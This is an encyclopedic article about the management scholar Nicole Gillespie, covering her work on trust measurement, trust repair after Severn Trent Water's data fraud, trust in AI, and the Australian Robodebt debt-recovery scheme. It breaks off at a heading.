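# Nicole Gillespie: career and research on trust in organisations and in artificial intelligence

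## Career, honours and early research on trust

Nicole Gillespie is an Australian organisational psychologist and professor of management. She studies how trust forms and breaks down, and what restores it. She is Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School and at the University of Melbourne's Faculty of Business and Economics.

For much of her career, Gillespie studied leaders, work teams and companies. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) draw on her work mainly because she later applied the same ideas to AI. With the professional services firm KPMG, she runs large international surveys of public trust in AI. She has also served on a think tank on responsible AI at Australia's National AI Centre. Melbourne Business School's profile *Nicole Gillespie* places her 2021 review of research on trust in AI, written with three colleagues, in the top 1% of most cited papers worldwide.

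### Education, posts and honours

Gillespie earned a Bachelor of Arts and an honours degree at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, then a doctorate at the University of Melbourne. Her thesis, which bibliographies date to 2004, was about leadership and trust in "knowledge-based teams", groups whose main resource is what their members know. In 2005 she wrote two book chapters with Leon Mann on a related subject, the leadership of research and development teams. She also holds a teaching certificate from the University of Warwick in England.

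The University of Queensland's profile *Professor Nicole Gillespie* lists her early faculty and research positions: Swinburne University of Technology, the University of Melbourne, Melbourne Business School, Warwick Business School, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, and the University of Queensland. She was at Warwick in 2006. In January 2010 she joined the University of Queensland Business School, where she rose from associate professor to professor and became the first holder of the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. She still held that chair in November 2021. She then returned to the University of Melbourne, where she holds a joint appointment with its business school. The university's announcement *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie* describes the focus of the post as organisational trust, and trust in AI in particular. The post includes a research programme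 with KPMG Australia. She remains an honorary professor at the University of Queensland.

The Australia and New Zealand School of Government made Gillespie a Fellow in 2019 for her contribution to public management. In 2021 the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia elected her as one of its 37 new Fellows (University of Queensland, *Academy welcomes UQ trio*, 2021). She is also an International Research Fellow at Oxford University's Centre for Corporate Reputation. Her prizes include the University of Queensland Business School's 2016 research award and five teaching awards. With Mattia Anesa, a former doctoral student, she won two best paper awards from the Academy of Management, the main international association of management scholars.

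Gillespie co-wrote a 2013 policy note for the UK Parliament on restoring trust in financial services. She has also done research or consulting for organisations including Barclays, UBS, the Royal Flying Doctor Service and the Australian Army.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The dominant definition of trust in Gillespie's field comes from a 1995 article by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to act well. Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a party deserve trust, which they identified as ability (competence to do the job), benevolence (care for those affected) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles such as honesty and fairness).

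Suppose a couple hire a new babysitter. Her trustworthiness consists of her skill with small children, her kindness and her honesty about how the evening went. The couple's trust is their willingness to leave the child with her. They may leave the child with a careless sitter because they read a glowing but false reference, or stay at home even though the sitter is excellent because their last one let them down.

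Mismatches like these are possible because trust depends on more than the other person's qualities. In *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, Dietz and Den Hartog (2006) distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the trusted party, from trusting, which is an act of the other party. People also differ in their general readiness to trust anyone, which Colquitt, Scott and LePine treat as separate from both in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*. People tend to fit new information to attitudes they already hold. Outside safeguards, such as a contract or a professional code, can also make it feel safe to rely on someone they know very little about.

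In an early study by Strickland (1958), managers who monitored subordinates closely ended up more distrustful than managers who did not, although the subordinates were equally trustworthy. Constant monitoring prevents managers from learning how their staff would behave without it.

### The Behavioral Trust Inventory

Gillespie presented the Behavioral Trust Inventory, a set of ten questions, at the Academy of Management's 2003 meeting in Seattle. It addresses the problem that, if trust and trustworthiness are different, a questionnaire about one does not measure the other. Each question begins "How willing are you to…" and concerns a particular person, such as the respondent's leader or a teammate. Five questions are about reliance and five are about disclosure.

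- **Reliance:** depending on the leader's judgement about work; depending on the leader's skills; letting the leader handle an important issue on one's behalf; counting on the leader to describe one's work accurately to others; counting on the leader's backing in a difficult situation.
- **Disclosure:** sharing personal feelings; confiding about private matters that affect one's work; being honest about how one feels about the job, frustrations included; discussing work problems that someone could use against one; sharing personal beliefs.

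An employee can agree that her manager is competent and decent without risking anything. Asking whether she would tell that manager about a problem that might later count against her introduces risk, which separates trust from a good opinion. Two employees with the same view of the manager may answer differently, perhaps because one of them is on probation. Willingness to rely on a supervisor can also differ from willingness to disclose things to them. Gillespie observed that an employee may be confident that her supervisor will represent her work well and still not want to discuss personal problems with that supervisor.

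Dietz and Den Hartog compared fourteen questionnaires on trust at work, including Gillespie's, and found that most covered only beliefs about the other person's trustworthiness. Hers was the only one devoted entirely to the decision to trust. She intended it for use alongside a measure of beliefs, so that researchers could see how far one leads to the other. Dietz and Den Hartog considered it a strength that none of her items contains the word "trust", since asking people whether they trust their boss can provoke an emotional answer. They also cited her finding that a stated intention to trust predicts later behaviour better than an assessment of trustworthiness alone.

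The method is limited because people who say they would confide in a manager may not do it, and Dietz and Den Hartog pointed out that none of the fourteen questionnaires recorded actual risk-taking. (Gillespie had commented on drafts of their paper, so they were not complete outsiders to her work.) The confusion she was trying to clear up has persisted. *Trust Profiles*, a study of work engagement and employees' intentions to leave, repeats the warning that researchers who say they are studying trust may be studying trustworthiness.

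### How trust grows: the 2006 review

A questionnaire of this kind still measures trust on only one day. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) argued in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* that this was the field's main weakness. Most studies were "snapshots" that measured trust once and related it to something else, such as job satisfaction. Such studies reveal little about how trust between two people rises or falls. The three authors sorted the existing theories into four models and compared what each implied about where trust starts and what changes it.

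| Model | What counts as trust | Where trust starts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Choosing to cooperate, usually in a laboratory game | At zero, if the players know nothing about each other | It grows when the other player cooperates in return and drops sharply otherwise |
| One-dimensional | Positive expectations and willingness to be vulnerable, with distrust at the other end of the same scale | Disputed: at zero, fairly high, or in distrust | It grows with evidence of the other's qualities and falls when the other disappoints |
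| Two-dimensional | Confident positive expectations, with distrust as a separate scale | Low trust and low distrust | Reasons for both build up as people deal with each other in more settings |
| Transformational | Different kinds of trust, resting on calculation, knowledge or shared identity | In calculation of costs and benefits | Repeated dealings turn calculation into knowledge and, in a few relationships, into shared identity |

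The behavioural model has the advantage that researchers can observe the behaviour it describes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each decide whether to cooperate or exploit the other, and the experimenter counts the cooperative moves. But a player may stop cooperating out of boredom or by mistake, so the count may not accurately measure trust.

Some evidence also contradicts the idea that trust starts at zero. In a survey that Lewicki and colleagues cite, business students with no history together reported remarkably high trust in one another. Surgical teams and cockpit crews often have to work together immediately, and the proposed explanation is "swift trust", in which each member relies on the others' training and roles before knowing them personally.

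The two-dimensional model allows someone to trust and distrust the same person. Lewicki and colleagues give the example of a spouse trusted with the children but not with the sports car. They also describe a farmer who leaves vegetables on an unattended stand and relies on passers-by to pay, but locks the cash box and bolts it down. Gillespie's 2003 data gave the model some support, because distrust was statistically distinct from both trust and trustworthiness.

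According to the transformational model, trust begins with calculation. Most relationships stop short of the deepest kind of trust, and some never get past the first. Customers of a dry cleaner, for example, need only good cleaning at a fair price. The evidence for the model was mixed. When McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi tried to measure its kinds of trust across different relationships, their results did not support treating calculating trust as a single kind.

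The review therefore favoured no single approach, and the shortage of studies following the same people over time would have made it hard to choose one. Its authors called for repeated measurement in real workplaces, along with diaries, interviews and case studies that could show why ratings changed. They also urged researchers to match their questionnaires to their definitions and to reuse good questionnaires. They cited an earlier count of 119 trust measures, only 11 of which had appeared in more than one study. Their advice seems to have had limited effect, since *Measuring team trust*, a later review, found 46 different measures in use in research on team trust.

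They also asked whether more trust is always better. In one study of self-managing teams, members who trusted each other highly were reluctant to check each other's work, and performance could suffer when they also had a lot of individual autonomy.

### Trust and team performance: the 2016 meta-analysis

A single study like that cannot settle whether trust generally helps teams, and published results had been inconsistent. De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016) addressed the question in *Trust and team performance*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 112 independent studies covering 7,763 teams. Teams whose members trusted one another more tended to perform better, with an average correlation of .30.

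A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one. At .30, on the usual statistical assumptions, a team with above-average trust has about a 60% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if trust made no difference. Differences in trust account for about 9% of the variation in performance between teams. The rest comes from skill, resources, luck and other factors, but de Jong and colleagues describe the effect as above average in size.

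The relationship between team members' trust in each other and team performance held after the researchers controlled for past performance, which weakens the explanation that teams trust each other because they have performed well. It also held after they controlled for the team's trust in its leader, so it does not just reflect having a good leader. The correlation does not prove that raising a team's trust would improve its results.

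The strength of the link varied with how much members' tasks depended on one another and how unevenly skill and authority were spread across the team. According to ScienceForWork's summary *Trust*, trust appears to matter most where a few members make the decisions and least where people can work fairly independently. This fits the definition of trust, since people who don't depend on others have little to be vulnerable about.

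Morrissette (2020), in *Trust and performance in business teams*, objected that the 2016 analysis had treated teams, firms, school districts and schools as equivalent. This is a fair criticism of the exact figure, because trust may work differently in a five-person team than across a whole firm, but it weakens the general conclusion less. A meta-analysis with the same title, limited to business teams, pooled 55 studies of 3,671 teams and again found a large positive relationship between trust and performance.

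### Human resource practices and employee trust

Gillespie has continued her research on organisations since turning to AI. She published a model of how organisations repair trust in 2009, and has since written about how Chinese employees come to trust German supervisors (2023) and about trust violations in not-for-profit organisations (2024). *Human Resource Practices and Employee Trust*, a systematic review published in the *Journal of Management* in April 2025, collects the evidence on how practices such as training, pay and appraisal relate to employees' trust in their supervisor, management, fellow employees and the organisation as a whole.

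Bundles of practices were associated with higher trust in management, in fellow employees and in the organisation. The links between single practices and trust varied with the party being trusted, and trust in each party predicted different outcomes. An employer who introduces a new appraisal scheme, for instance, cannot assume that any trust it builds in top management will extend to the supervisors who carry out the appraisals.

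## Repairing trust after an organisation fails: the Severn Trent fraud

Gillespie developed her account of trust repair with Graham Dietz of Durham University, who had also co-written the comparison of trust questionnaires. In *Trust Repair after an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), they asked how an employer can regain its employees' trust after an accounting fraud, a fatal accident or a similar disaster.

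### The 2009 model

Most earlier research on trust repair was about two people, one of whom had let the other down. In a typical experiment, the victim knew little about the offender, the offender either apologised or denied the offence, and the stakes were low.

Gillespie and Dietz doubted that such findings carry over to organisations. Employees judge an employer by the conduct of many people, from the chief executive to their own line manager. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend knows what happened and why, but blame for an industrial accident may be spread across several departments. The failure is often public, and employees can use their inside knowledge to check management's story. A single apology is therefore rarely enough.

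They reserved the term "organisation-level failure" for cases that meet three conditions:

- The failure is serious enough to threaten the organisation's legitimacy, because it raises doubts about the organisation's ability to do its basic job or about its ethics.
- It harms stakeholders, or could harm them. Even if the victims are customers, employees may feel ashamed, fear for their jobs and wonder whether they will be next.
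- Its cause lies inside the organisation, in what people did or neglected to do with the organisation's authority or help.

The model divides an organisation's system into six parts. The four internal parts are leadership and management practice; culture and climate; strategy; and structures, policies and processes. The two external parts are governance, such as regulation, and public reputation. All six affect whether employees see their employer as trustworthy, but Gillespie and Dietz held that only the internal parts contribute directly to a failure, since firms in the same difficult environment do not all fail. They expected several internal parts to contribute even when one person seems responsible. For example, Nick Leeson's trading destroyed Barings Bank, but weaknesses in the bank's culture, strategy, management and controls made that trading possible.

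An organisation repairs trust through two mechanisms. Distrust regulation uses reforms and controls, such as new checks or the removal of a bonus that rewarded cheating, to show that the same failure will not happen again. Trustworthiness demonstration uses words and actions, such as an apology or compensation, to give fresh evidence of ability, benevolence and integrity. An organisation needs both, because an apology does not prevent a repeat and a new audit rule does little to show concern for the victims.

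The balance between them depends on the type of failure. Good performance is convincing after a blunder because people assume that the incompetent cannot perform well, but honest behaviour is less convincing after a fraud because dishonest people can behave honestly when it suits them. Gillespie and Dietz therefore predicted that controls would matter more after a breach of integrity or benevolence. They also argued that reforms must be consistent with one another, since an ethics course, for example, will change little if managers still reward staff only for hitting targets.

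They proposed four stages:

1. **Immediate response.** Managers acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and deal with any known danger.
2. **Diagnosis.** Investigators look for causes across the whole organisation and report them accurately and openly. A rushed diagnosis can do as much damage as a slow one.
3. **Reforming interventions.** If the organisation was responsible, it apologises and offers compensation. It also reforms whatever contributed to the failure.
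4. **Evaluation.** Managers check whether the reforms have worked. Gillespie and Dietz considered this stage helpful but not essential.

### The deception at Severn Trent Water

The model rested on theory and published accounts of past failures. In *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (2014), Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey applied it to Severn Trent Water, a British utility serving about 4 million households and businesses. They combined it with a similar model by Pfarrer and colleagues of how a disgraced organisation regains legitimacy with all its stakeholders. Steve Lockey later worked with Gillespie on trust in AI.

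British water companies are regional monopolies, so the regulator, Ofwat, sets their performance targets and limits their prices. It relies on figures that the companies supply, because it lacks the resources to audit them. From 2000 to 2005 Severn Trent Water gave Ofwat false figures. In 2002 an employee warned his boss, in an email headed "Lies, damn lies and statistics", that meeting the targets would require selecting data dishonestly. The boss approved the false figures anyway. The company reported leaks of 340 million litres a day when the true figure was around 514 million, according to 4NI's *Severn Trent Fined £2m Over 'Water Leak Lies'* (2008).

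**The first management's response.** In 2004 another employee used the company's whistleblowing procedure to object to the manipulation. The board told Ofwat and announced an inquiry, as the model recommends, but it also publicly denied the allegations. It gave the inquiry to the auditors who had just approved the company's accounts. Senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report, and the board sent Ofwat an edited summary that left out key evidence. The company also began disciplinary proceedings against the whistleblower and put one of the managers he had accused in charge of the hearing.

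The whistleblower went to the *Mail on Sunday*, which in November 2004 published allegations of a £75 million fraud. Ofwat opened its own inquiry in January 2005 and later brought in the Serious Fraud Office.

**A new immediate response and diagnosis.** Most of the board left in early 2005. A year later the new managers learned that the customer relations department had been falsifying data too, a problem much like the one their predecessors had mishandled. They promptly told Ofwat, agreed terms for an internal investigation and promised to disclose everything it found. An experienced manager whom staff saw as independent of the board led the work, and outside assessors checked it. After thirty interviews over six months, the investigators blamed weak leadership and a corrupted culture as well as poor procedures. They had also found written instructions for distorting the data and for switching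 to the official manuals if an inspector came. The company gave these instructions to Ofwat as soon as they were found.

In March 2006 Ofwat published interim findings on the original allegations and ordered Severn Trent to cut customers' bills by £42 million. The company thought the figure too high but accepted it, apologised "unreservedly" and volunteered £10.6 million in refunds. It also tightened its financial controls, spent £45 million on reducing leaks, rewrote its whistleblowing policy and tied board members' work to 20 performance indicators.

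Senior managers toured the company's sites and told groups of about 50 employees that the company was guilty. Many employees blamed the whistleblower or the customer relations team. The chief executive asked whether anyone could claim to follow every procedure without errors or omissions, and nobody could. In an article for managers, Dietz and Gillespie reported that the ethics training also let employees discuss times when they had felt compromised. Some employees remained cynical because they had seen managers contradict their own words before.

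Severn Trent received two penalties in 2008 and contested neither. Ofwat fined it £35.8 million, of which the company attributed £34.7 million to misreported customer service data and £1.1 million to poor service. In a separate case at the Old Bailey, the company pleaded guilty to two offences over leakage data from 2001 and 2002. The judge fined it £2 million and ordered it to pay £220,000 in costs. The £2.2 million often given as the court fine includes both amounts.

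Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey saw the court fine as evidence that companies benefit from cooperating, because the judge had reduced it from £4 million to £2 million for the early plea and the company's cooperation. But The Independent's *Severn Trent Water is fined £2m over false leakage data* (2008) reported that some analysts had predicted £70 million, and cooperation explains little of the gap between that figure and the actual fine. According to the Birmingham Post, the judge had to follow precedents that included modest fines for safety offences in which people had died.

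**Evaluation.** The company tracked its performance indicators and published the results. In December 2009 it won the industry's Utility of the Year award, and the judges praised its ability to learn from difficult years.

### What fitted the model and what extended it

The case fits the model most closely on the harm done by a defensive response. The first board could have dealt with the false data internally, but its denials and its treatment of the whistleblower brought in the press, the regulator and the prosecutors. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey also found support for open investigation, full explanation, acceptance of punishment and voluntary compensation.

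Other details fit the 2009 model less well. The model centred on employees, but the new managers concentrated on the regulator and customers until the reforms began. They also did not give staff a full account of the 2008 Ofwat case, and the company's lawyer said that employees welcomed this because they wanted to move on.

The three authors added three proposals to the theory:

- **Replace the leaders.** People who presided over a scandal tend to defend their earlier decisions, and new leaders can admit fault more easily.
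- **Reform the culture as well as the rules.** Severn Trent Water already had official procedures, and staff had learned to work around them.
- **Give employees a positive identity.** The chief executive wanted them to face what had happened and still take pride in becoming the best water company in the country.

These proposals can conflict. The company kept attributing the fraud to the "previous regime", which protected the remaining staff's pride but also made it easier for them to see the fraud as someone else's problem. Under the model, an apology should accept responsibility, but the company's apology did so only indirectly.

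The contrast between the two boards was also imperfect. According to the study's timeline, the whistleblower faced a disciplinary hearing on charges of gross misconduct in March 2006. The old board had started the case, but the new one had been in charge for a year by then. He received compensation in 2007.

### How strong is the evidence?

The researchers interviewed five senior managers and a long-standing union official. They also studied 14 internal documents, 241 media reports, regulators' publications and the company's annual reports. Two of the researchers analysed the material separately, and they say none of their main themes is based on interviews alone.

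Even so, most of the interviewees had reason to present the recovery as a success, and they were recalling events from years earlier. None of the departed executives took part. According to Accountancy Age's *Ex-Severn Trent FD hits back at dishonesty claims*, one of them, the former finance director, disputed the official account, saying that Ofwat had been reasonably well informed about the leakage problems and that the court had heard a selective version of events. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

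It is also hard to generalise from one company, especially a monopoly. Unlike a bank or a supermarket, Severn Trent Water could admit to fraud without risking the loss of customers to a competitor. Its share price fell significantly only once, after Ofwat's interim findings, and recovered within a week, so the company may have had little investor trust to regain.

The award is weak evidence that the company regained trust. The judges included consumer representatives and investors as well as people from the industry, but they assessed the company's performance and conduct. Nobody measured stakeholders' trust before and after the scandal.

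The performance figures are more informative. The company rose from joint last in the industry for customer service in 2005–06 to joint first in 2008–09, and written complaints fell from 68,874 in 2006–07 to 20,895 three years later. But these figures come from the company's annual reports and from Ofwat, which depended on company data, and the company had also ranked joint first in 2004–05 based on misleading data. Employee motivation rose from 76% to 83% and then dropped to 74%, so the recovery looks less secure inside the company than outside it.

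Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey added a postscript about Severn Trent Laboratory Services, where inspectors found fabricated test results in 2010. The laboratory company had the same parent as the water company, but its managers had not been part of the water company's reforms. The water company was later fined £1.5 million for illegal sewage discharges in 2018 (Defra, *Severn Trent Water fined £1.5m for sewage discharges*, 2021). That was a different kind of failure and does not show that the old dishonesty had returned.

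### Apology or denial?

The case bears on a dispute about what to say after a breach of integrity. In experiments published in 2004, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks found that apologies worked better than denials after a failure of competence, but worse after a failure of integrity. A likely reason is that people treat one dishonest act as a sign of lasting bad character, and an apology confirms the act while a denial leaves some doubt. Poppo and Schepker (2010) likewise favoured denial for organisations, but Tomlinson, Dineen and Lewicki advised offenders always to apologise and to admit fault where it exists.

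Gillespie and Dietz favoured apology over denial because, by their definition, an organisation is at least partly responsible for an organisation-level failure, and because employees often know enough to expose a lie. They also noted that even Kim and colleagues' work suggests denial fails once evidence of guilt emerges.

At Severn Trent Water, denial failed and an apology accompanied the recovery. The case is good evidence against denying misconduct that a whistleblower can prove, but weaker evidence that apologies generally work better. The company changed its leaders, investigation methods and message at about the same time, and by 2006 the evidence against the company was much stronger. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey accepted that a more cautious response may be reasonable when guilt is unclear, and called for research on whether openness works equally well without new leaders.

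The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the experiments concern an accusation that might be false, whereas the 2009 model begins after a failure for which the organisation is responsible. But managers often have to make a statement before they know whether their organisation is at fault. Dietz and Gillespie advised them to avoid denials where guilt is likely and to consider delaying the apology until an investigation has established responsibility.

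### Six ways to repair trust

Dietz died in 2014. The following year Gillespie co-edited a special issue of *Organization Studies* on trust repair, dedicated to his memory. Its introduction, *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015), sorted the available methods into six mechanisms, each with its own weaknesses.

| Mechanism | How it can restore trust | A weakness |
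|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Investigations produce a shared account of what went wrong | Interested parties dispute the account, or the inquiry uncovers something worse |
| Relational | Apologies, punishment and compensation ease victims' anger | Outsiders cannot easily tell remorse from a show of remorse |
| Regulation and formal control | Laws, rules and sanctions deter misconduct | Strict rules reduce flexibility and can signal distrust of staff |
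| Ethical culture and informal control | Shared values and leaders' example guide behaviour | An unethical culture is very hard to change |
| Transparency and accountability | Outsiders can see how the organisation works and performs | They still have to trust it to disclose bad news |
| Transference | A trusted third party lends its credibility | The third party may refuse, or damage its own reputation |

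Severn Trent Water shows the problem with transparency. Ofwat received plenty of information, but the information was false.

A method that repairs trust with one group can weaken it with another. The German engineering company Siemens used several of the mechanisms after a bribery scandal. It paid more than €1 billion in fines, replaced its leaders and appointed a co-founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International as an adviser. It also introduced strict internal rules, which reassured outsiders but frustrated employees, who found it harder to deal flexibly with customers and suppliers.

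Bachmann and colleagues reviewed the limits of each mechanism and concluded that no single one is enough to repair trust. They did not test combinations, and they left open which mechanisms work best together, in what order, and whether this varies between countries and industries.

### Keeping trust during a crisis

*Preserving Organizational Trust During Disruption* (Gustafsson, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) studied four organisations that risked losing trust as they faced budget cuts or falling revenue after the global financial crisis. Dietz, who had worked on the project, is a co-author. The team interviewed 21 managers and held focus groups with 73 other employees. Trust had largely survived in an employee-owned retailer, an engineering company and a city council, but had broken down in a government department.

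Managers at all three successful organisations explained why change was necessary and linked it to a believable future, which the researchers call "cognitive bridging". They made time for employees' fears and offered practical support ("emotional embodying"). They consulted staff and tried to apply the same rules to everyone ("inclusive enacting"). At the engineering company, for example, everyone, regardless of rank, worked shorter hours for 25% less pay, which saved some jobs. The council stopped recruiting from outside and matched existing staff to its vacancies.

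These practices drew on what employees already trusted about the organisation. The retailer's managers appealed to its founding commitment to its members' happiness, while the engineering company relied on its close relations with trade unions. Managers in all three organisations saw themselves more as guardians of the organisation than as agents of change.

The government department's staff had expected fairness and respect for their expertise. Instead, its leaders made decisions centrally and brought in consultants for the hardest parts. Some line managers also manipulated staff ratings to favour their own teams. The department also went through a merger and lost an important area of work, so its managers' conduct may not fully explain the difference.

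Even the successful organisations made mistakes. Some of the retailer's staff felt that managers had hidden a 20% pay cut until the last moment, and the engineering company made 50 people redundant at Christmas. Trust survived among most of the people the researchers spoke to, but the study did not capture the views of those who had left, who probably had more reason to feel betrayed. The crisis's external cause may also have helped preserve trust. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that if employees had blamed their own managers for the crisis, they might have seen it as a breach of trust from the start.

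## From organisations to AI: the KPMG chair and the debt recovery case

Before she studied AI, Gillespie worked on telehealth, or health care delivered at a distance. The University of Queensland's list of her publications includes a 2015 paper on what predicts whether elderly Australians take up telehealth at home, and a 2016 study of how providers experience working apart from their patients. Several more are about teledermoscopy, in which people photograph their own moles with a phone for a specialist to examine.

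This research had already raised the question of when people will accept a service delivered through technology. A woman who sends in a photograph of a mole relies on an app and on a doctor she may never meet, and with AI there may be no doctor. Gillespie's University of Queensland profile lists both virtual health care and AI among the settings that strain trust.

### The KPMG chair

According to Campus Morning Mail's *Cogin gets the engagement wheels turning at UoQ*, KPMG agreed around late 2018 to fund a three-year chair in organisational trust at the University of Queensland, along with a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. KPMG and the university formalised the partnership and created the chair in 2019, according to the university's *Trust issues* (2021).

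When the University of Queensland announced the chair, Julie Cogin, dean of the business school, cited recent royal commissions into misconduct in banking and other fields. Royal commissions are Australia's highest form of public inquiry. KPMG Australia's chairman, Alison Kitchen, said that trust had come up in almost every meeting of her first year in the job.

Gillespie said she would use the post to turn research on building and repairing trust into guidance for companies. The announcement also introduced a new project on trust in the digital age. She said AI and technologies such as blockchain were "reconfiguring trust processes" and creating new problems of privacy, security and human rights.

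AI was therefore part of the chair's work from the beginning, but her first report with KPMG was about organisations in general. In *Trustworthy by Design*, Gillespie and Fentener van Vlissingen (2019) argued that major trust failures are predictable and preventable, so organisations should plan for trustworthiness instead of waiting for a scandal.

### The 2021 review: who is vulnerable to AI?

The AI programme began with two publications, a review of existing research and a practical guide for organisations. Steve Lockey, the review's lead author, had worked with Gillespie on the Severn Trent study and later co-led the surveys of public trust in AI.

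For *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues searched for work published since 2000 on what leads people to trust AI, and kept 102 articles. They applied the same strict idea of trust as Gillespie's earlier questionnaire and left out papers that had actually measured something else, such as attraction to a robot. They wrote that someone who relies on an AI system without good reason has only hope or blind faith.

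The review identified five features of AI that create vulnerability, and set out what each puts at risk for three groups. One group is experts, such as doctors who use a diagnostic system in their work.

| Feature of AI | Experts who work with it | People its decisions affect | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions are hard to explain | They may be unable to justify or oversee the output | They may be unable to understand a decision or give meaningful consent | Power shifts towards those who understand the technology |
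| Output can be inaccurate or unfair | They answer for the harm | They suffer harmful or discriminatory treatment | Bias becomes entrenched |
| Automation replaces human work | They lose skills, professional identity or jobs | They lose human contact and become data points | Unemployment rises, and one system's failure may set off others |
| Some systems seem human | They rely on the system too much | They share too much or fall for manipulation | Human relationships may weaken |
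| AI needs masses of data | They answer for breaches of privacy | They lose control of personal information | Mass surveillance becomes easier |

The experiments in the review suggest that people can come to trust AI more without the AI deserving it. People generally trust a system more when its output is explained, but a plausible explanation can also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Human-like features usually raise trust too. In one study, they also reduced the loss of trust when a virtual agent's performance got worse, which could leave people trusting an unreliable agent.

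More information does not always help. When an automated grading tool gave students a lower mark than they expected, explaining the procedure protected their trust, but adding detail about how the tool had calculated the raw grade did not.

People also do not always act according to how much they trust a system. Participants in one experiment followed instructions from a robot they considered untrustworthy. In a street game, teams often ignored automated advice that was entirely accurate, even though the organisers had told them they needed it to progress.

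Of the 58 empirical papers, 47 were experiments. People may behave differently in a driving simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, than in a self-driving car on the road. Most research covered a single group, usually individual users or experts, and few studies compared groups with different things at stake. Work on mass data collection was mostly theoretical. Lockey and colleagues called for field experiments and for case studies that follow several groups over time. They also wanted to know what helps people trust a system only as far as the evidence justifies, because most studies had examined only what increases trust.

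### The 2020 model of trustworthy AI

The practical guide, *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020), came out two months before the review. It adapted the three qualities of a trustworthy party to AI. Ability means that a system suits its purpose and reliably produces accurate output. Integrity means that it respects ethical principles, human rights and the law. "Humanity" replaces benevolence and means that the designers aim to benefit users and other people, or at least to do no harm. People form these expectations about the developers and operators as well as the system, which makes sense because benevolence is an attitude and is easier to attribute to the people running a system than to the software.

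The model has six parts:

- **Organisational alignment:** The system fits the organisation's purpose and values, staff have the right skills, and it is clear who is accountable at each stage.
- **Data:** The data are good enough for the task, and staff can trace where they came from.
- **Algorithms:** Developers document how the system works, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They also keep records that allow others to reproduce its results.
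- **Security:** The organisation protects the system from attack and prevents outsiders from identifying people in anonymised data.
- **Legal:** The organisation follows the rules on AI, privacy and business conduct.
- **Ethics:** The organisation assesses possible harm, checks for unfair outcomes and explains how the system reaches its decisions. People with enough knowledge oversee it, and anyone it affects can ask for a human review.

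These aims sometimes conflict. Publishing the details of a system helps people understand it but also helps attackers, so Gillespie and colleagues advise organisations to weigh the benefit against the risk. They also recommend closer oversight where the risks are higher, and cite Mastercard, which set up a council to approve high-risk uses of AI.

The guide draws on interviews with 18 people, many of them at KPMG, and on published cases. It is a reasonable checklist, but not evidence that organisations following it become more trusted. Gillespie also worked on responsible AI as a member of the National AI Centre's think tank.

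### Robodebt: how the scheme created false debts

One of the guide's examples of harmful automation was Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme that Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, introduced in 2016 to recover overpaid benefits. Gillespie studied the scheme with Tapani Rinta-Kahila, Ida Asadi Someh, Marta Indulska and Shirley Gregor. Their main paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and System Destructiveness* (2021), won a medal for the best paper in the *European Journal of Information Systems*. They also wrote a teaching case, *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (2023).

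The system compared Centrelink's records with those of the tax office. Centrelink recorded fortnightly income, which determined a person's benefit, but the tax office recorded only a yearly total. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses his job. For the remaining 13 fortnights he earns nothing and correctly receives A$500 in benefits each time. The system averages his A$26,000 income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when he was out of work. Under a simplified rule that removes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$200, that income would entitle him to only A$100 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by A$400 each time, and it bills him for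 A$5,200 that he does not owe.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for casual workers and people who move in and out of jobs, who are also among those most likely to need benefits.

### Who had to prove what

Centrelink had used data matching before Robodebt, but its caseworkers treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They checked the records and contacted the person or the employer. Under Robodebt, the system sent debt letters without any human check, sometimes to old addresses.

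Anyone who disputed a debt had to find old payslips and bank statements to disprove it, even though Centrelink was legally responsible for proving that the debt existed. People with many past employers were more likely to receive a false debt and had more paperwork to find. The letters did not mention the averaging or give the number of the compliance helpline, and Centrelink told its staff to direct callers to a website that many found hard to use.

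If people did not pay, the government took money from their benefits or tax refunds, or passed the debt to private collectors. Some recipients reported depression, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. Centrelink's staff could not cope with the number of distressed callers and visitors. Many employees left, and the rest came close to striking.

In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, said the system was working and would continue. That year the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended improvements, and a Senate committee called on the government to suspend the scheme. Centrelink brought in two revised versions, with clearer letters and more helpline staff, but kept the averaging and still left people to disprove their debts. People who appealed to an independent tribunal consistently won. Centrelink accepted those rulings in the individual cases but did not apply them to anyone else.

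Victoria Legal Aid sued the government in September 2019 on behalf of one recipient, and the court ruled the debt unlawful. The government then froze automated debt collection. In June 2021 a federal judge approved a class action settlement worth at least A$1.8 billion. The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022). A royal commission into the scheme began in 2022.

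### Why it continued for so long

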